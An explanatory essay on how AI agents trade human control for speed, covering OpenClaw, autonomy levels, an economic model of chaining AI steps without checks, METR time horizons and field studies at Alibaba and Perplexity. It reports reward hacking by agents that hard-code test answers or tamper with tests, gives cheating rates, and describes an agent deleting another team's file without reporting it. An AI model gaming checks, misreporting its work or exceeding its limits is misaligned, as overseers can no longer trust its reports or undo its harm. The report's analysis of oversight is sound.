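# Efficiency and Control When AI Agents Act on Their Own

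## What changes when AI acts instead of advising

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking steps itself. An AI assistant produces suggestions or drafts for a person to act on, as the chatbots that became common in 2023 did. Developers have since connected the same kind of model to email accounts, databases and payment systems, so its output can trigger actions directly. Work goes faster, largely because nobody has to read, approve and carry out each step. But the people who did this also caught mistakes and were accountable for the ones they missed.

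An organisation that uses agents trades some control for speed. Control here means that the people responsible for an agent can, in practice, set limits on it, see what it does, stop it and undo its actions.

### One invoice, handled twice

Suppose a firm receives an invoice for 120 cartons of paper at €42 each, €5,040 in all, but the purchase order is for 100 cartons, or €4,200. An accounts clerk has to deal with the €840 difference.

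With an assistant, the clerk copies both documents into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The assistant replies that the supplier has billed for 20 more cartons than the firm ordered, and drafts an email asking for a credit note. Nothing has happened outside the chat window yet. The clerk may remember that a colleague ordered another 20 cartons by phone, or may count the boxes in the warehouse. The draft may be too sharp for a supplier that has twice let the firm pay late. If everything looks right, the clerk sends the email, waits for an answer and then corrects the ledger.

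With an agent, the clerk gives one instruction at the start of the month to sort out any discrepancies in the supplier invoices. The agent finds the invoice in the mailbox, looks up the order, notices the 20 missing cartons, writes to the supplier from the firm's address and lowers the amount payable in the ledger to €4,200. The clerk reads a line about it in a summary the next morning.

The assistant and the agent do the same analysis, but with the agent, the clerk no longer makes a series of small decisions that they may hardly have noticed making before. The clerk used to decide whether the two documents were enough or the warehouse count mattered, whether the explanation was correct, whether to send a letter and in what tone, and whether to change the books immediately or wait for the supplier's reply. If the phone order was real, the assistant's mistake stays in an unsent draft, whereas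 the agent's mistake has already reached the supplier and the ledger.

In the second version, the clerk delegates by giving the agent a goal and the authority to choose and take the steps towards it.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn one into an agent, developers wrap it in a second program, which engineers call a harness, and give it a list of tools. A tool is a piece of software for one kind of action, such as searching a mailbox, reading an order or changing a ledger entry. The harness then runs a loop:

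1. It passes the model the goal, along with standing instructions, notes from earlier work and the list of tools.
2. The model writes a plan, which may be only a line or two.
3. The model writes a request for one tool call, for instance to look up the purchase order.
4. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
5. The model, working from this longer text, requests another call or gives a final answer, which ends the loop.

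In the invoice case, the lookup returns 100 cartons, which leads the agent to send the email and then request the ledger change. Nobody wrote this sequence down beforehand. Older office automation follows rules that a programmer fixed in advance, while an agent picks each step based on the last result. This makes agents useful for untidy work but also makes their steps hard to predict.

A person can review the model's request in step 3 before the harness acts on it in step 4. Developers can have the harness show an approval prompt, which asks for permission to take that one action, and wait for a reply. The loop also works without the prompt, so they can leave it out. The harness's permissions are separate from this approval. They come from the accounts and credentials it uses, and may allow much more than the task requires. For example, a login that lets an agent correct one invoice will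 often let it alter every other entry in the same ledger.

### OpenClaw and access across applications

A cross-application agent can read something in one program and act on it in another, as the invoice agent did with the mailbox, the order system and the ledger, while an agent confined to one program can do only what that program does. The best-known real example of a cross-application agent is OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. Admirers called it "AI with hands", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. It became very popular about two months after its release. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the project drew 2 million visitors within days and that Mac Minis sold out as hobbyists looked for machines to run their agents around the clock.

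OpenClaw's documentation describes a "gateway", a program on the user's computer or server that links a language model of the user's choice to chat applications, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Slack, iMessage and Microsoft Teams. The user can therefore write to the agent much as they would to a colleague. According to *Agents Unleashed*, the agent can act on local files, email, calendars, websites and the user's money, depending on what the user allows. The agent keeps its memory between sessions in text files. One of them, SOUL.md, contains the rules for its behaviour, but the agent can edit that file as well as the user can, so it is a weak place to put a limit.

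OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 in August 2026 gave two household examples. In the first, the agent watches an inbox for messages from the children's school and forwards the important ones to Telegram. In the second, the user's brother asks by iMessage which iPad the user bought for their father, and the user asks the agent, which searches the email for the receipt and answers the brother. The second request is as easy to make as the first, but it needs access to two applications and ends with a message to someone who never dealt with the agent's settings and may not know that an agent wrote it.

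Winston Ma, who teaches at NYU School of Law, argues in Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026) that OpenClaw was built from existing components, without a breakthrough in the underlying models. He attributes most of the improvement to giving agents more access, chiefly to identities and credentials, transaction data and the user's own computer. On this account, the same access makes an agent both useful and risky, so a firm cannot remove it without losing the benefit.

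OpenClaw also starts work without a message from anyone. A timer called the "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of login, according to OpenClaw's documentation from before version 2.0. The agent then reads a checklist in a file named HEARTBEAT.md. A typical list might include checking for urgent unread email every half hour and for meetings that need preparation every two hours. If nothing needs attention, the agent returns a fixed code word, which the software discards, and the user sees nothing. If the file is missing, the heartbeat runs anyway and the model works out what to do. Unless the user sets active hours, the heartbeat runs day and night, up to 48 times a day.

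A chatbot does nothing between questions, so its user's attention limits how much it can do. The timer removes that limit. An invoice agent with a heartbeat could pay the €840 before the clerk knew the invoice had arrived.

By the end of August 2026 the excitement about OpenClaw had faded. The technology site TechSpot found that the remaining users mostly gave it narrow jobs such as inbox monitoring and flight comparisons, while larger companies had built its design into products like ChatGPT Work, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Scout. People still disagree about OpenClaw. Advocates see it as a useful early stage of delegating work to machines. Linux Journal's *OpenClaw in 2026* quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, calling it "probably the single most important release of software". Critics see gaps that nobody manages. In IBM's *OpenClaw*, the research scientist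 Kaoutar El Maghraoui warned that a highly capable agent without proper safety controls can create major vulnerabilities, especially at work.

### Five roles for the user

The two invoice stories are near opposite ends of a scale of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, divides that scale into five levels and names each after the user's remaining role.

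| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plan the work and make all the decisions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, often without a way to take over |
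| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supply passwords, approve or refuse |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything and finds its own way round obstacles | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The difference between consultant (level 3) and approver (level 4) is the easiest to miss. An agent at level 3 might ask the clerk how the firm usually treats deliveries that exceed the order. At level 4 it would show the clerk a finished email and ask for a yes or no. The clerk can then reject the email but no longer helps shape it, and does not see any issues the agent did not raise. At level 5 the clerk has no veto. The clerk can still switch the agent off, which prevents further steps but does not recall emails already sent.

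The essay defines autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. Its main claim is that developers can choose autonomy separately from capability, meaning how well the agent performs tasks. It illustrates this with an imaginary research agent that has the same model, tools, surroundings and request at all five levels of autonomy, so that only the user's role changes. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre one may run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Autonomy is also separate from access. In the essay's example, an agent that can use only a calculator but processes calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy and very little power to affect anything.

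Using definitions and worked examples, the essay successfully argues that more capable models do not force anyone to remove the approval prompt. Firms may still choose to remove it, and the essay acknowledges one pressure to do so, which is that the usual tests of agents measure how accurately they complete tasks alone. At level 5, it argues, the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. The exceptions are closed environments, where actions have no outside consequences, and material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

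An agent's level of autonomy in use may also differ from the level it was designed for. The essay lists rubber-stamping as an open problem for level 4. If the clerk approves every email without reading it, the clerk is effectively an observer. A stricter measure of autonomy would be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, which cannot be determined from a design document.

### How many firms use agents

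*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, which ran from May 4 to June 8, 2026. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning it had moved beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 percent.

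Forty-seven percent of all respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20 percent for agents. No more than 12 percent reported scaling agents in any single function, and this was most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. A large company with agents in only one department still counts towards the 40 percent.

The rise from 27 to 40 percent is based on respondents' own accounts of their employers, and it doesn't measure how much agents do without review, which matters most for control. The survey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", which includes both agents that ask permission for every email and agents that never ask.

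### Three meanings of control in a firm

When a clerk has to press "send" on an AI assistant's draft, that step lets the clerk stop a bad email, serves as a review of the assistant's work, and makes the email the clerk's own. People in firms call each of these "control", and an agent that sends its own email removes all three.

Control in the sense of limiting risk means restricting what an agent can do. The firm might give the invoice agent a login that cannot change a ledger entry by more than €500, so the €840 correction would have to wait for a person. Another limit is a sandbox, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. TechSpot noted that OpenClaw 2.0 leaves it off by default. In the McKinsey survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 6 percent of respondents who reported the largest gains from AI were much more likely than others to say that their organisations were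 working to reduce "unauthorized or unintended" actions. Careful limits may have helped them, but those organisations also run agents in more functions and so have more reason to worry about such actions.

Control in the sense of oversight means that people watch, approve, correct and stop what agents do. This takes attention, which does not grow with the number of agents. Brian Elliott, a former executive at Google and Slack, told an Irish Times columnist about hearing that engineers should use ten agents at once, but Elliott has learnt to run no more than two or three. Oversight can fail even when an agent stays within its limits. An agent limited to entries under €500 can still post a hundred wrong entries of €400 if nobody checks them.

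Control as responsibility, or accountability, determines who must explain an action, put it right and pay for the harm. The agent cannot fill this role. Ma points out in Bloomberg Government that it has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and that its supposed duty of loyalty consists of written instructions to a model, which no court currently enforces. Yet its actions still bind the person or firm that authorised it. The supplier who receives the mistaken complaint about 20 cartons will treat it as the firm's complaint and will want to speak to someone. In the first version, that person was the clerk, who had read the email before it went out.

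## How removing human checks between steps saves time

A clerk who uses an AI assistant spends time explaining the job and then reading the result. Three separate requests take three explanations and three readings, while an agent that does all three jobs in a row needs one of each. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) built an economic model around this saving. They define an AI chain as a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output, and they work out when a firm that wants to save time would choose one.

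### Manual, augmented and automated steps

In the model, work is a fixed sequence of steps, and the firm has nothing to sell until all of them are finished. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if the AI does it and a person checks the result, and automated if the AI does it and passes the result to another AI step without a human check.

Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If the data scientist asks an AI system for the report, and the AI finds and analyses the data as part of the same request, defining the question and presenting the report are still manual. The search and the analysis are automated, and the drafting is augmented because the data scientist checks the report. These three AI steps form one chain. In this model, a person always checks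 the output of a single AI step that has human work on either side, so AI works unsupervised only when another AI step follows.

### The formula for a chain

People's time is the only cost in the model. The AI itself is free to use, roughly as it is under a flat subscription. Let *t* be the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check one attempt at a step, and let *q* be the probability that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the person sends it back and checks again. The person always spends *t* once, and with probability 1 − *q* is then back at the start, so the expected time *E* is

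*E* = *t* + (1 − *q*)*E*, which gives *E* = *t*/*q*.

If each check takes four minutes and the AI gets a step right half the time, checking its attempts until one is right takes eight minutes on average. This average is *t*/*q*, where *t* is the time per check and *q* is the AI's chance of getting the step right on each attempt. For a step on its own, the firm compares *t*/*q* with the time a person would need to do the step by hand.

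An attempt at a whole chain succeeds only if every step in it does. If the steps fail independently of one another, the probability of that is the product of their success probabilities. The person checks only the last output, so each attempt costs the last step's checking time, *t*ₙ, and the expected time for the chain is

*t*ₙ / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

This formula does not include the checking times of the earlier steps, so the only drawback of adding a step to a chain is a lower chance of success.

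### A worked example

Demirer and colleagues illustrate the formula with three abstract steps. Suppose step 1 is finding every document about a delivery, step 2 is working out why the quantities differ, and step 3 is writing to the supplier. The paper gives no units for the times, so this example uses minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time for one check | AI success probability | Expected time if AI does it alone (*t*/*q*) |
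|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

Checking step 1 takes as long as doing it, for example because the only way to spot a missing document is to search again. If each step is assigned separately, the person should do steps 1 and 2 and the AI should do step 3, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes in total. If the AI does all three and the person checks only the letter, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The chain fails about three times out of four, but each failure adds only another four-minute check.

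The AI does step 2, even though a person would take about half the time, because having a person do it would break the chain. Step 1 would then need either 25 minutes of manual work or a 25-minute check. Letting the AI do both steps adds about 11 minutes of expected retries but removes 31 minutes of manual work. Without step 1, giving step 2 to the AI would take longer overall, since including it in a chain with step 3 adds 10.4 minutes and saves only 6.

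Economists usually expect each piece of work to go to whoever has the comparative advantage in it. Demirer and colleagues prove that, with the right neighbouring steps, chaining can make it better to give a step to AI, however large the person's advantage in that step. The proof covers a step and its two immediate neighbours and holds the rest of the workflow fixed.

The example also shows that most of the time saving is possible without removing every check. If the person checks the AI's work after steps 2 and 3, the formula gives 16.7 minutes, only about a minute more than the full chain. Nearly all the time saved comes from the person no longer doing or checking step 1.

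### Why the order of steps matters

Steps have to be adjacent to share a check, so two jobs made of the same steps can gain very different amounts from AI. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two easy steps and two hard ones. Each easy step takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to check, and AI succeeds at it with probability 0.7. The hard steps have the same numbers as step 2 above. None of the four is worth giving to AI on its own. An easy step would take 6/0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, slightly more than by hand.

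If easy and hard steps alternate, no chain of AI steps saves time, so a person does everything in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps come first, the AI can do both before a single check. This takes 6/(0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 minutes instead of the 16 a person would need, and reduces the total to 24.2 minutes. Half of the work is easy in both workflows, but only the second uses any AI.

For longer workflows, Demirer and colleagues define a fragmentation index, which estimates a workflow's cost from how scattered its AI-friendly steps are. In the simplest case, every check takes one unit of time and every step takes at least one unit by hand. Reordering the steps then affects the index only by changing which success probabilities are next to each other. The higher the sum of the products of neighbouring probabilities, the lower the estimated cost. They prove that this rough guide lies between a quarter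 and five quarters of the lowest cost the firm could achieve.

### Why gains come suddenly

A firm that already uses AI for a step saves a little more each time the AI improves. Once the AI becomes reliable enough for a longer chain, the firm reorganises the work. Demirer and colleagues show this with steps 2 and 3 from the example. They use α, a number between 0 and 1, for the general quality of AI, and set the success probabilities at α¹¹ for the hard step and α for the easy one.

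| AI quality (α) | Cheapest arrangement | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.50 | A person does both steps | 14 |
| 0.50 to about 0.92 | A person does the hard step and checks the AI's work on the easy one | 6 + 4/α |
| Above about 0.92 | The AI does both steps and a person checks the end | 4/α¹² |

Raising α from 0 to 0.50 saves no time. Between 0.50 and 0.92, the time falls slowly from 14 minutes to 10.3, and between 0.92 and 1 it falls to 4. A small increase in α saves almost 29 times as much time just above the 0.92 threshold as just below it. The paper compares this to steam engines, electricity and computers, which brought modest gains until firms had reorganised production around them.

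Human involvement drops abruptly at the threshold, from a person doing the hard step to nobody looking at the result, although both arrangements take 10.3 minutes there. A firm that considers only time would make that change to save seconds, when the chain still fails in about six out of ten attempts.

Over a longer period, the firm can save on wages too. In the model, a job's wage depends on the skills it requires, and an automated step requires none. The firm can therefore hire someone who can judge the letter but could not have done the search. This person costs less, but the firm may no longer employ anyone who would recognise a bad search.

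### Evidence that firms work this way

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know for each step whether AI could do it, whether people already used AI for it, and which steps came before and after. They started with O\*NET, a US database of roughly 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters had judged which tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. They measured actual use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the chatbot Claude to the same tasks. O\*NET does not give the order of tasks, so they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put them in order.

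Their second sample, a catalogue of business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center, avoids that guess because it lists steps in the order that practitioners recorded. It has 13,482 steps in 525 process groups. The catalogue has no information on AI, so they gave each step the labels of the most similar O\*NET task. Many steps had no good match, and only 4 percent count as done with AI, compared with 13 percent in O\*NET.

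The model predicts that AI steps will appear in runs, and they do. The average run was 1.45 steps long in O\*NET and 1.16 in the catalogue, longer than in 1,000 random reshuffles of each. But averages this low mean that more than half of the runs in both were a single step.

A step should also be more likely to go to AI if the steps next to it do. Among 10,708 O\*NET tasks, a task was 11 percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did. After controlling for occupation group or type of activity, the difference was 4 to 6 points, and AI use two tasks away no longer predicted AI use on the task.

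The prediction about scattered steps held in the catalogue, where workflows whose AI-friendly steps were more scattered used less AI, even when the share of such steps was the same. O\*NET showed no detectable effect. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to task order, which practitioners recorded for the catalogue and a language model inferred for O\*NET. That is plausible, though the catalogue's labels are less reliable than O\*NET's.

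The paper presents all of these results as associations, not as proof of cause. A bigger limitation for the question of control is that the data record where people used a chatbot but not whether they checked its output before continuing. Someone with a chat window open for one task may keep using it for the next and still read every answer. The tests support the claim that AI use clusters, but they don't measure whether people skipped checks, which is the proposed explanation.

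### When failures are not independent

Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps gives the probability that all of them succeed only if failures are independent. In practice, an unusual invoice may cause the agent to fail at several steps. For the same success rate at each step, this kind of dependence makes the whole chain more likely to succeed. If two steps each succeed 70 percent of the time, both succeed in 49 percent of attempts when failures are independent, but in 70 percent when they always fail together.

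Dependence between attempts has the opposite effect. If a colleague ordered 20 extra cartons by phone and no document mentions it, the agent will get the invoice wrong on the second and third attempts as well. The formula, however, assumes that attempts are independent. An agent that always gets seven invoices in ten right and always fails on the other three has an average success rate of 0.7, but the average time per invoice is not *t*/0.7, because the clerk retries those three in vain and then does them by hand.

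### When the final check misses something

The formula also assumes that the person catches every failed output. In the three-step example, the person must judge a letter in four minutes, including whether the search behind it was complete, although checking the search takes 25 minutes. If a proper final check took more than about nine minutes, the chain would no longer be faster than the 35.4-minute arrangement.

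Suppose the check stays short but the person catches only nine failures in ten. Of 1,000 attempts at the chain, about 257 succeed and 743 fail, and the person lets 74 of the failures through, so more than a fifth of the accepted letters are wrong. If the person does steps 1 and 2 correctly and only checks the AI's letter, the same quality of checking lets through about one wrong letter in a hundred. With the formula adjusted for missed failures, the expected time for the chain falls from 15.6 minutes to 12.1. This happens because the person sends fewer attempts back, so a firm that tracks only time would see the missed errors as an improvement.

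Some failures are especially hard to catch because they look like successes. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the checks on a task while violating the task's intent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers to automated tests directly into their code, or tamper with the tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Yonathan Efroni (2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting this. Efroni's benchmark avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks and using software to detect when an agent takes them.

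The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Hamza Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

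The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, and the best recent ones rarely cheat. But Gray Swan, as quoted by TechRadar, argues that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, so "a rate that looks small still adds up to frequent dishonest actions". An agent that cheated at 4.1 percent of 25 daily opportunities would cheat about once a day. These rates apply only to situations that offer a shortcut, however, and how often an office agent meets one depends on the office.

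### When a failure costs more than a retry

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. An agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion, and sending the job back would not have restored the file.

In the chaining model, a failed attempt only adds one more check, which is reasonable for drafts. The three-step chain needs 3.9 attempts on average, so the clerk throws away about three bad letters before accepting one. If the agent sends each letter as it finishes, the supplier receives the bad ones too. Even damage that is easy to repair takes time to fix, and in this example the chain is no longer faster than the 35.4-minute arrangement once cleaning up after a failed attempt takes more than about seven minutes.

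*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the project Reward Hacking in the Wild, covers 3,607 users' complaints about AI agents, collected from public posts and sorted by severity using a language model. About 79 percent described no real damage or a loss the user could recover from. Another 17.1 percent involved a real cost to recover, and 3.4 percent involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about a disaster than a minor problem, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cause harm, but they do show that retrying is not always enough to fix a failure.

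The formula leaves out mistakes that nobody notices or that nobody can undo. The 15.6 minutes is the time the chain takes before counting any harm from those mistakes, which has to be calculated separately.

### How reliable agents are over long tasks

Whether long chains are practical depends on how long an agent can work before something goes wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, most of them in software, and a task's length is the time people need for it. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the models' results.

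*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. An agent can now attempt work that would take a skilled person more than three working days from a single instruction.

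On tasks that take a person 27 hours, the agent succeeds half the time. By the chaining formula, a person then checks an average of two attempts for each good result. If a check takes an hour and catches every failure, each good result takes two hours of human time instead of 27. If nobody checks, half of the results are wrong. A firm can therefore use the horizon to decide how much work to give an agent only if it checks the results reliably.

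Unchecked work requires a much higher success rate, and the horizon at that rate is much shorter. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each hour of a task, a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would correspond to about two hours at 95 percent and 23 minutes at 99 percent. These figures are rough because real failures may not be spread so evenly. In May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there were no data at 95 or 99 percent. METR does publish horizons at 80 percent, which are considerably shorter than those at 50 percent.

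The chaining model's assumptions also hold best for tasks like those in the tests. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points to limitations that METR had listed for its original tasks, including that software could score all of them automatically and that very few penalized a single mistake. Real work often has neither property. The November update added more open-ended tasks, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

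In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam examined data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. He found that the length of real tasks completed with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. Agents are improving on both real tasks and METR's benchmark, but a firm that used the benchmark to decide when to remove human checks would remove them too early.

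## What delegation gained and lost in measured use

The chaining model estimates the time people save by not checking each step, but not how customers and colleagues fare when an agent does the work. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested this in August 2024 on customers of its online marketplace Taobao. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026).

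### Shorter chats and lower ratings

Taobao's customer service workers are remote gig workers who text with about three customers at once. Alibaba randomly gave 302 of them an AI agent and left another 345 to work as before. The comparison covers 680,676 chats from the two weeks before Alibaba introduced the agent and the 17 days after.

The agent worked out a customer's problem from the order and earlier messages, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution using the same standard procedures as the workers. Alibaba let it handle only routine issues, which made up 5.8 percent of chats. A worker supervised each of these chats while handling their own and could take over at any point. Two monitoring programs also transferred a chat to the worker if they detected a frustrated customer or a request the agent couldn't handle.

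Relative to the control group, routine chats became 16.8 percent shorter, and their average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues also counted how many customers contacted Taobao again about the same issue within seven days. Repeat contacts after routine chats did not change significantly in the main analysis, which used daily averages for each worker. They rose significantly, by 2.5 percentage points, when the analysis used hourly averages, so the agent may have left a few more problems unsolved.

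Across all chats, routine or not, duration fell by 3.2 percent, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts.

Because Alibaba chose at random who got the agent, better workers or easier customers are unlikely to explain these differences. The ratings are less reliable because customers rated only 17 percent of chats, although this share was about the same in both groups. Models have improved so much since August 2024 that a current agent would probably solve more of the problems, but customers may still dislike dealing with one.

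### What happened when people took over

People took over about 65 percent of the chats that the agent started. To see how those chats went, Wang and colleagues matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a control worker had handled from the start. They matched on factors including the type of issue, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's earlier record.

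| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration, as the paper gives it | Duration, converted exactly | Rating (points) | Repeat contacts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −48% | −0.858 | No significant change |
| Technical takeover: the request was beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
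| Emotional takeover: the software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 |
| Human-initiated takeover: the worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 (weak evidence) |

The two duration columns differ because the paper estimates changes in the logarithm of duration and reports them as percentages. That works for small changes but overstates large decreases and understates large increases. The 16.8 percent decrease reported for all routine chats is actually about 15 percent.

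Technical takeovers added time but did not reduce quality. Emotional takeovers went badly on every measure. Workers sent fewer messages than in other takeovers (8.9 on average, compared with about 10), asked for less information and offered fewer concrete solutions, though they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers saw little chance of a good outcome in these chats. The software usually alerted workers only after the customer was already annoyed. Workers who stepped in on their own did so earlier and had better results.

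This supports early intervention but does not prove that it works, because Alibaba randomised the workers, not the takeovers. A chat counts as an emotional takeover only if the customer became frustrated, while the matched human chat may have gone smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers might have become just as frustrated with a human. The chats that the agent finished alone have the opposite bias, because nothing in them went wrong enough to trigger a takeover.

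Customers nevertheless rated those chats much lower, even though they were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think this was because of how the agent communicated. If each group's fall in rating is weighted by its share of chats, about two-thirds of the total fall comes from chats that no person took over, so better takeovers alone could not have prevented most of it.

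### Better service in the chats left to people

The workers with an agent also did better in the other 94 percent of chats, which the agent took no part in. These chats became 1.8 percent shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. The workers switched away from them less often and spent about six seconds less per chat attending to other customers. With the agent handling the routine chats, they seem to have given the harder ones more attention.

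The pay scheme may have encouraged this. Alibaba paid a quality bonus for the harder chats, but it paid for routine chats by number, no matter who resolved them. A worker who let the agent struggle while concentrating on another customer therefore lost little or no pay.

These small improvements matter because they apply to so many chats. If routine and other chats last equally long, roughly two-thirds of the overall time saving came from chats in which people did all the work. A firm that looked only at the agent's own chats would miss most of the benefit. It would also miss that the benefit depended on workers having attention to spare, and could lose that benefit by giving each worker more chats.

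### How long the work would have taken by hand

Unlike Taobao's customers, who did not ask for an agent, users of Perplexity Computer choose one, because the AI company Perplexity also offers them Search, an older product that answers questions. Computer, released in February 2026, carries out whole tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two Perplexity products.

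People tend to give an agent harder jobs than they give a chatbot, which would distort a simple comparison, so the researchers looked for users who had sent almost the same opening request to both products. The trade publication PPC Land, which examined the paper's methods, reports that they found 10,000 such pairs from 8,357 people. Computer worked for 26 minutes per session without the user, and Search for 33 seconds. These software running times show that users can hand over far more at once, but they don't measure how much time anyone saved.

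Yang and colleagues report that Computer cut the time to complete matched tasks by 87 percent, from 269 minutes to 36, and cut the cost by 94 percent. The researchers estimated the 269 minutes rather than timing people doing the tasks. According to PPC Land, they assumed that a person with only Search would do every step other than the research by hand, and they estimated how long this would take in two ways. One used a schedule of assumed times for the actions the agent had taken, and the other had a language model judge the time from the request.

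An estimate of human working time based on the agent's actions can be too high if the agent takes steps that a person would have skipped. Some Search users may also have wanted only a quick answer and never intended to do the rest of the work. But even if the work would have taken people half as long as the researchers estimated, Computer would still have saved 73 percent of the time. PPC Land notes that the cost advantage also held up when the researchers tested their assumptions.

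Three of the four authors work for Perplexity, and the comparison includes only Perplexity's products. The data come from Computer's first three months, when its users were mostly enthusiasts and paying subscribers.

The claim about quality is weaker than the claim about time. Yang and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction 55 percent less often with Computer than with Search. PPC Land gives the rates as 1.3 percent of requests for Computer and 2.9 percent for Search. The researchers counted users as dissatisfied if their next message repeated the request, corrected the answer or reported an error, so a user who accepted a polished but wrong spreadsheet would count as satisfied.

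Researchers without a product to sell found similar speeds but worse quality. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents with human workers on the same tasks. The agents were 88.3 to 96.6 percent faster and cost 90.4 to 96.2 percent less, but their work was worse, partly because they made things up and misused tools. People who fitted AI into their existing way of working became 24.3 percent more efficient. PPC Land adds that those who had AI automate the work became 17.7 percent slower once checking time was included. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may need less correction, but checking takes time even when the result is right.

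### How much work people hand over

OpenAI has the most detailed figures on how far delegation has gone. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. They classified requests with software so that no researcher had to read them. The number of weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers.

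Outside OpenAI, fewer than 1 percent of individual users of the company's products used Codex in the four weeks before June 11, compared with 17.3 percent of users with business accounts. Within OpenAI almost everyone used it, and it produced 99.8 percent of the text and code that staff generated with either Codex or ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI is not a typical workplace, because its staff know the models well, have no usage limits and can learn from coworkers who helped build them.

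Delegated jobs also became larger. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 70.2 percent of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6 percent had made one that would take more than eight hours. A language model estimated these times from the transcripts, and OpenAI calls the results "directional rather than exact". The 25.6 percent includes users who made only one such request, so it doesn't show how many routinely delegate a day's work.

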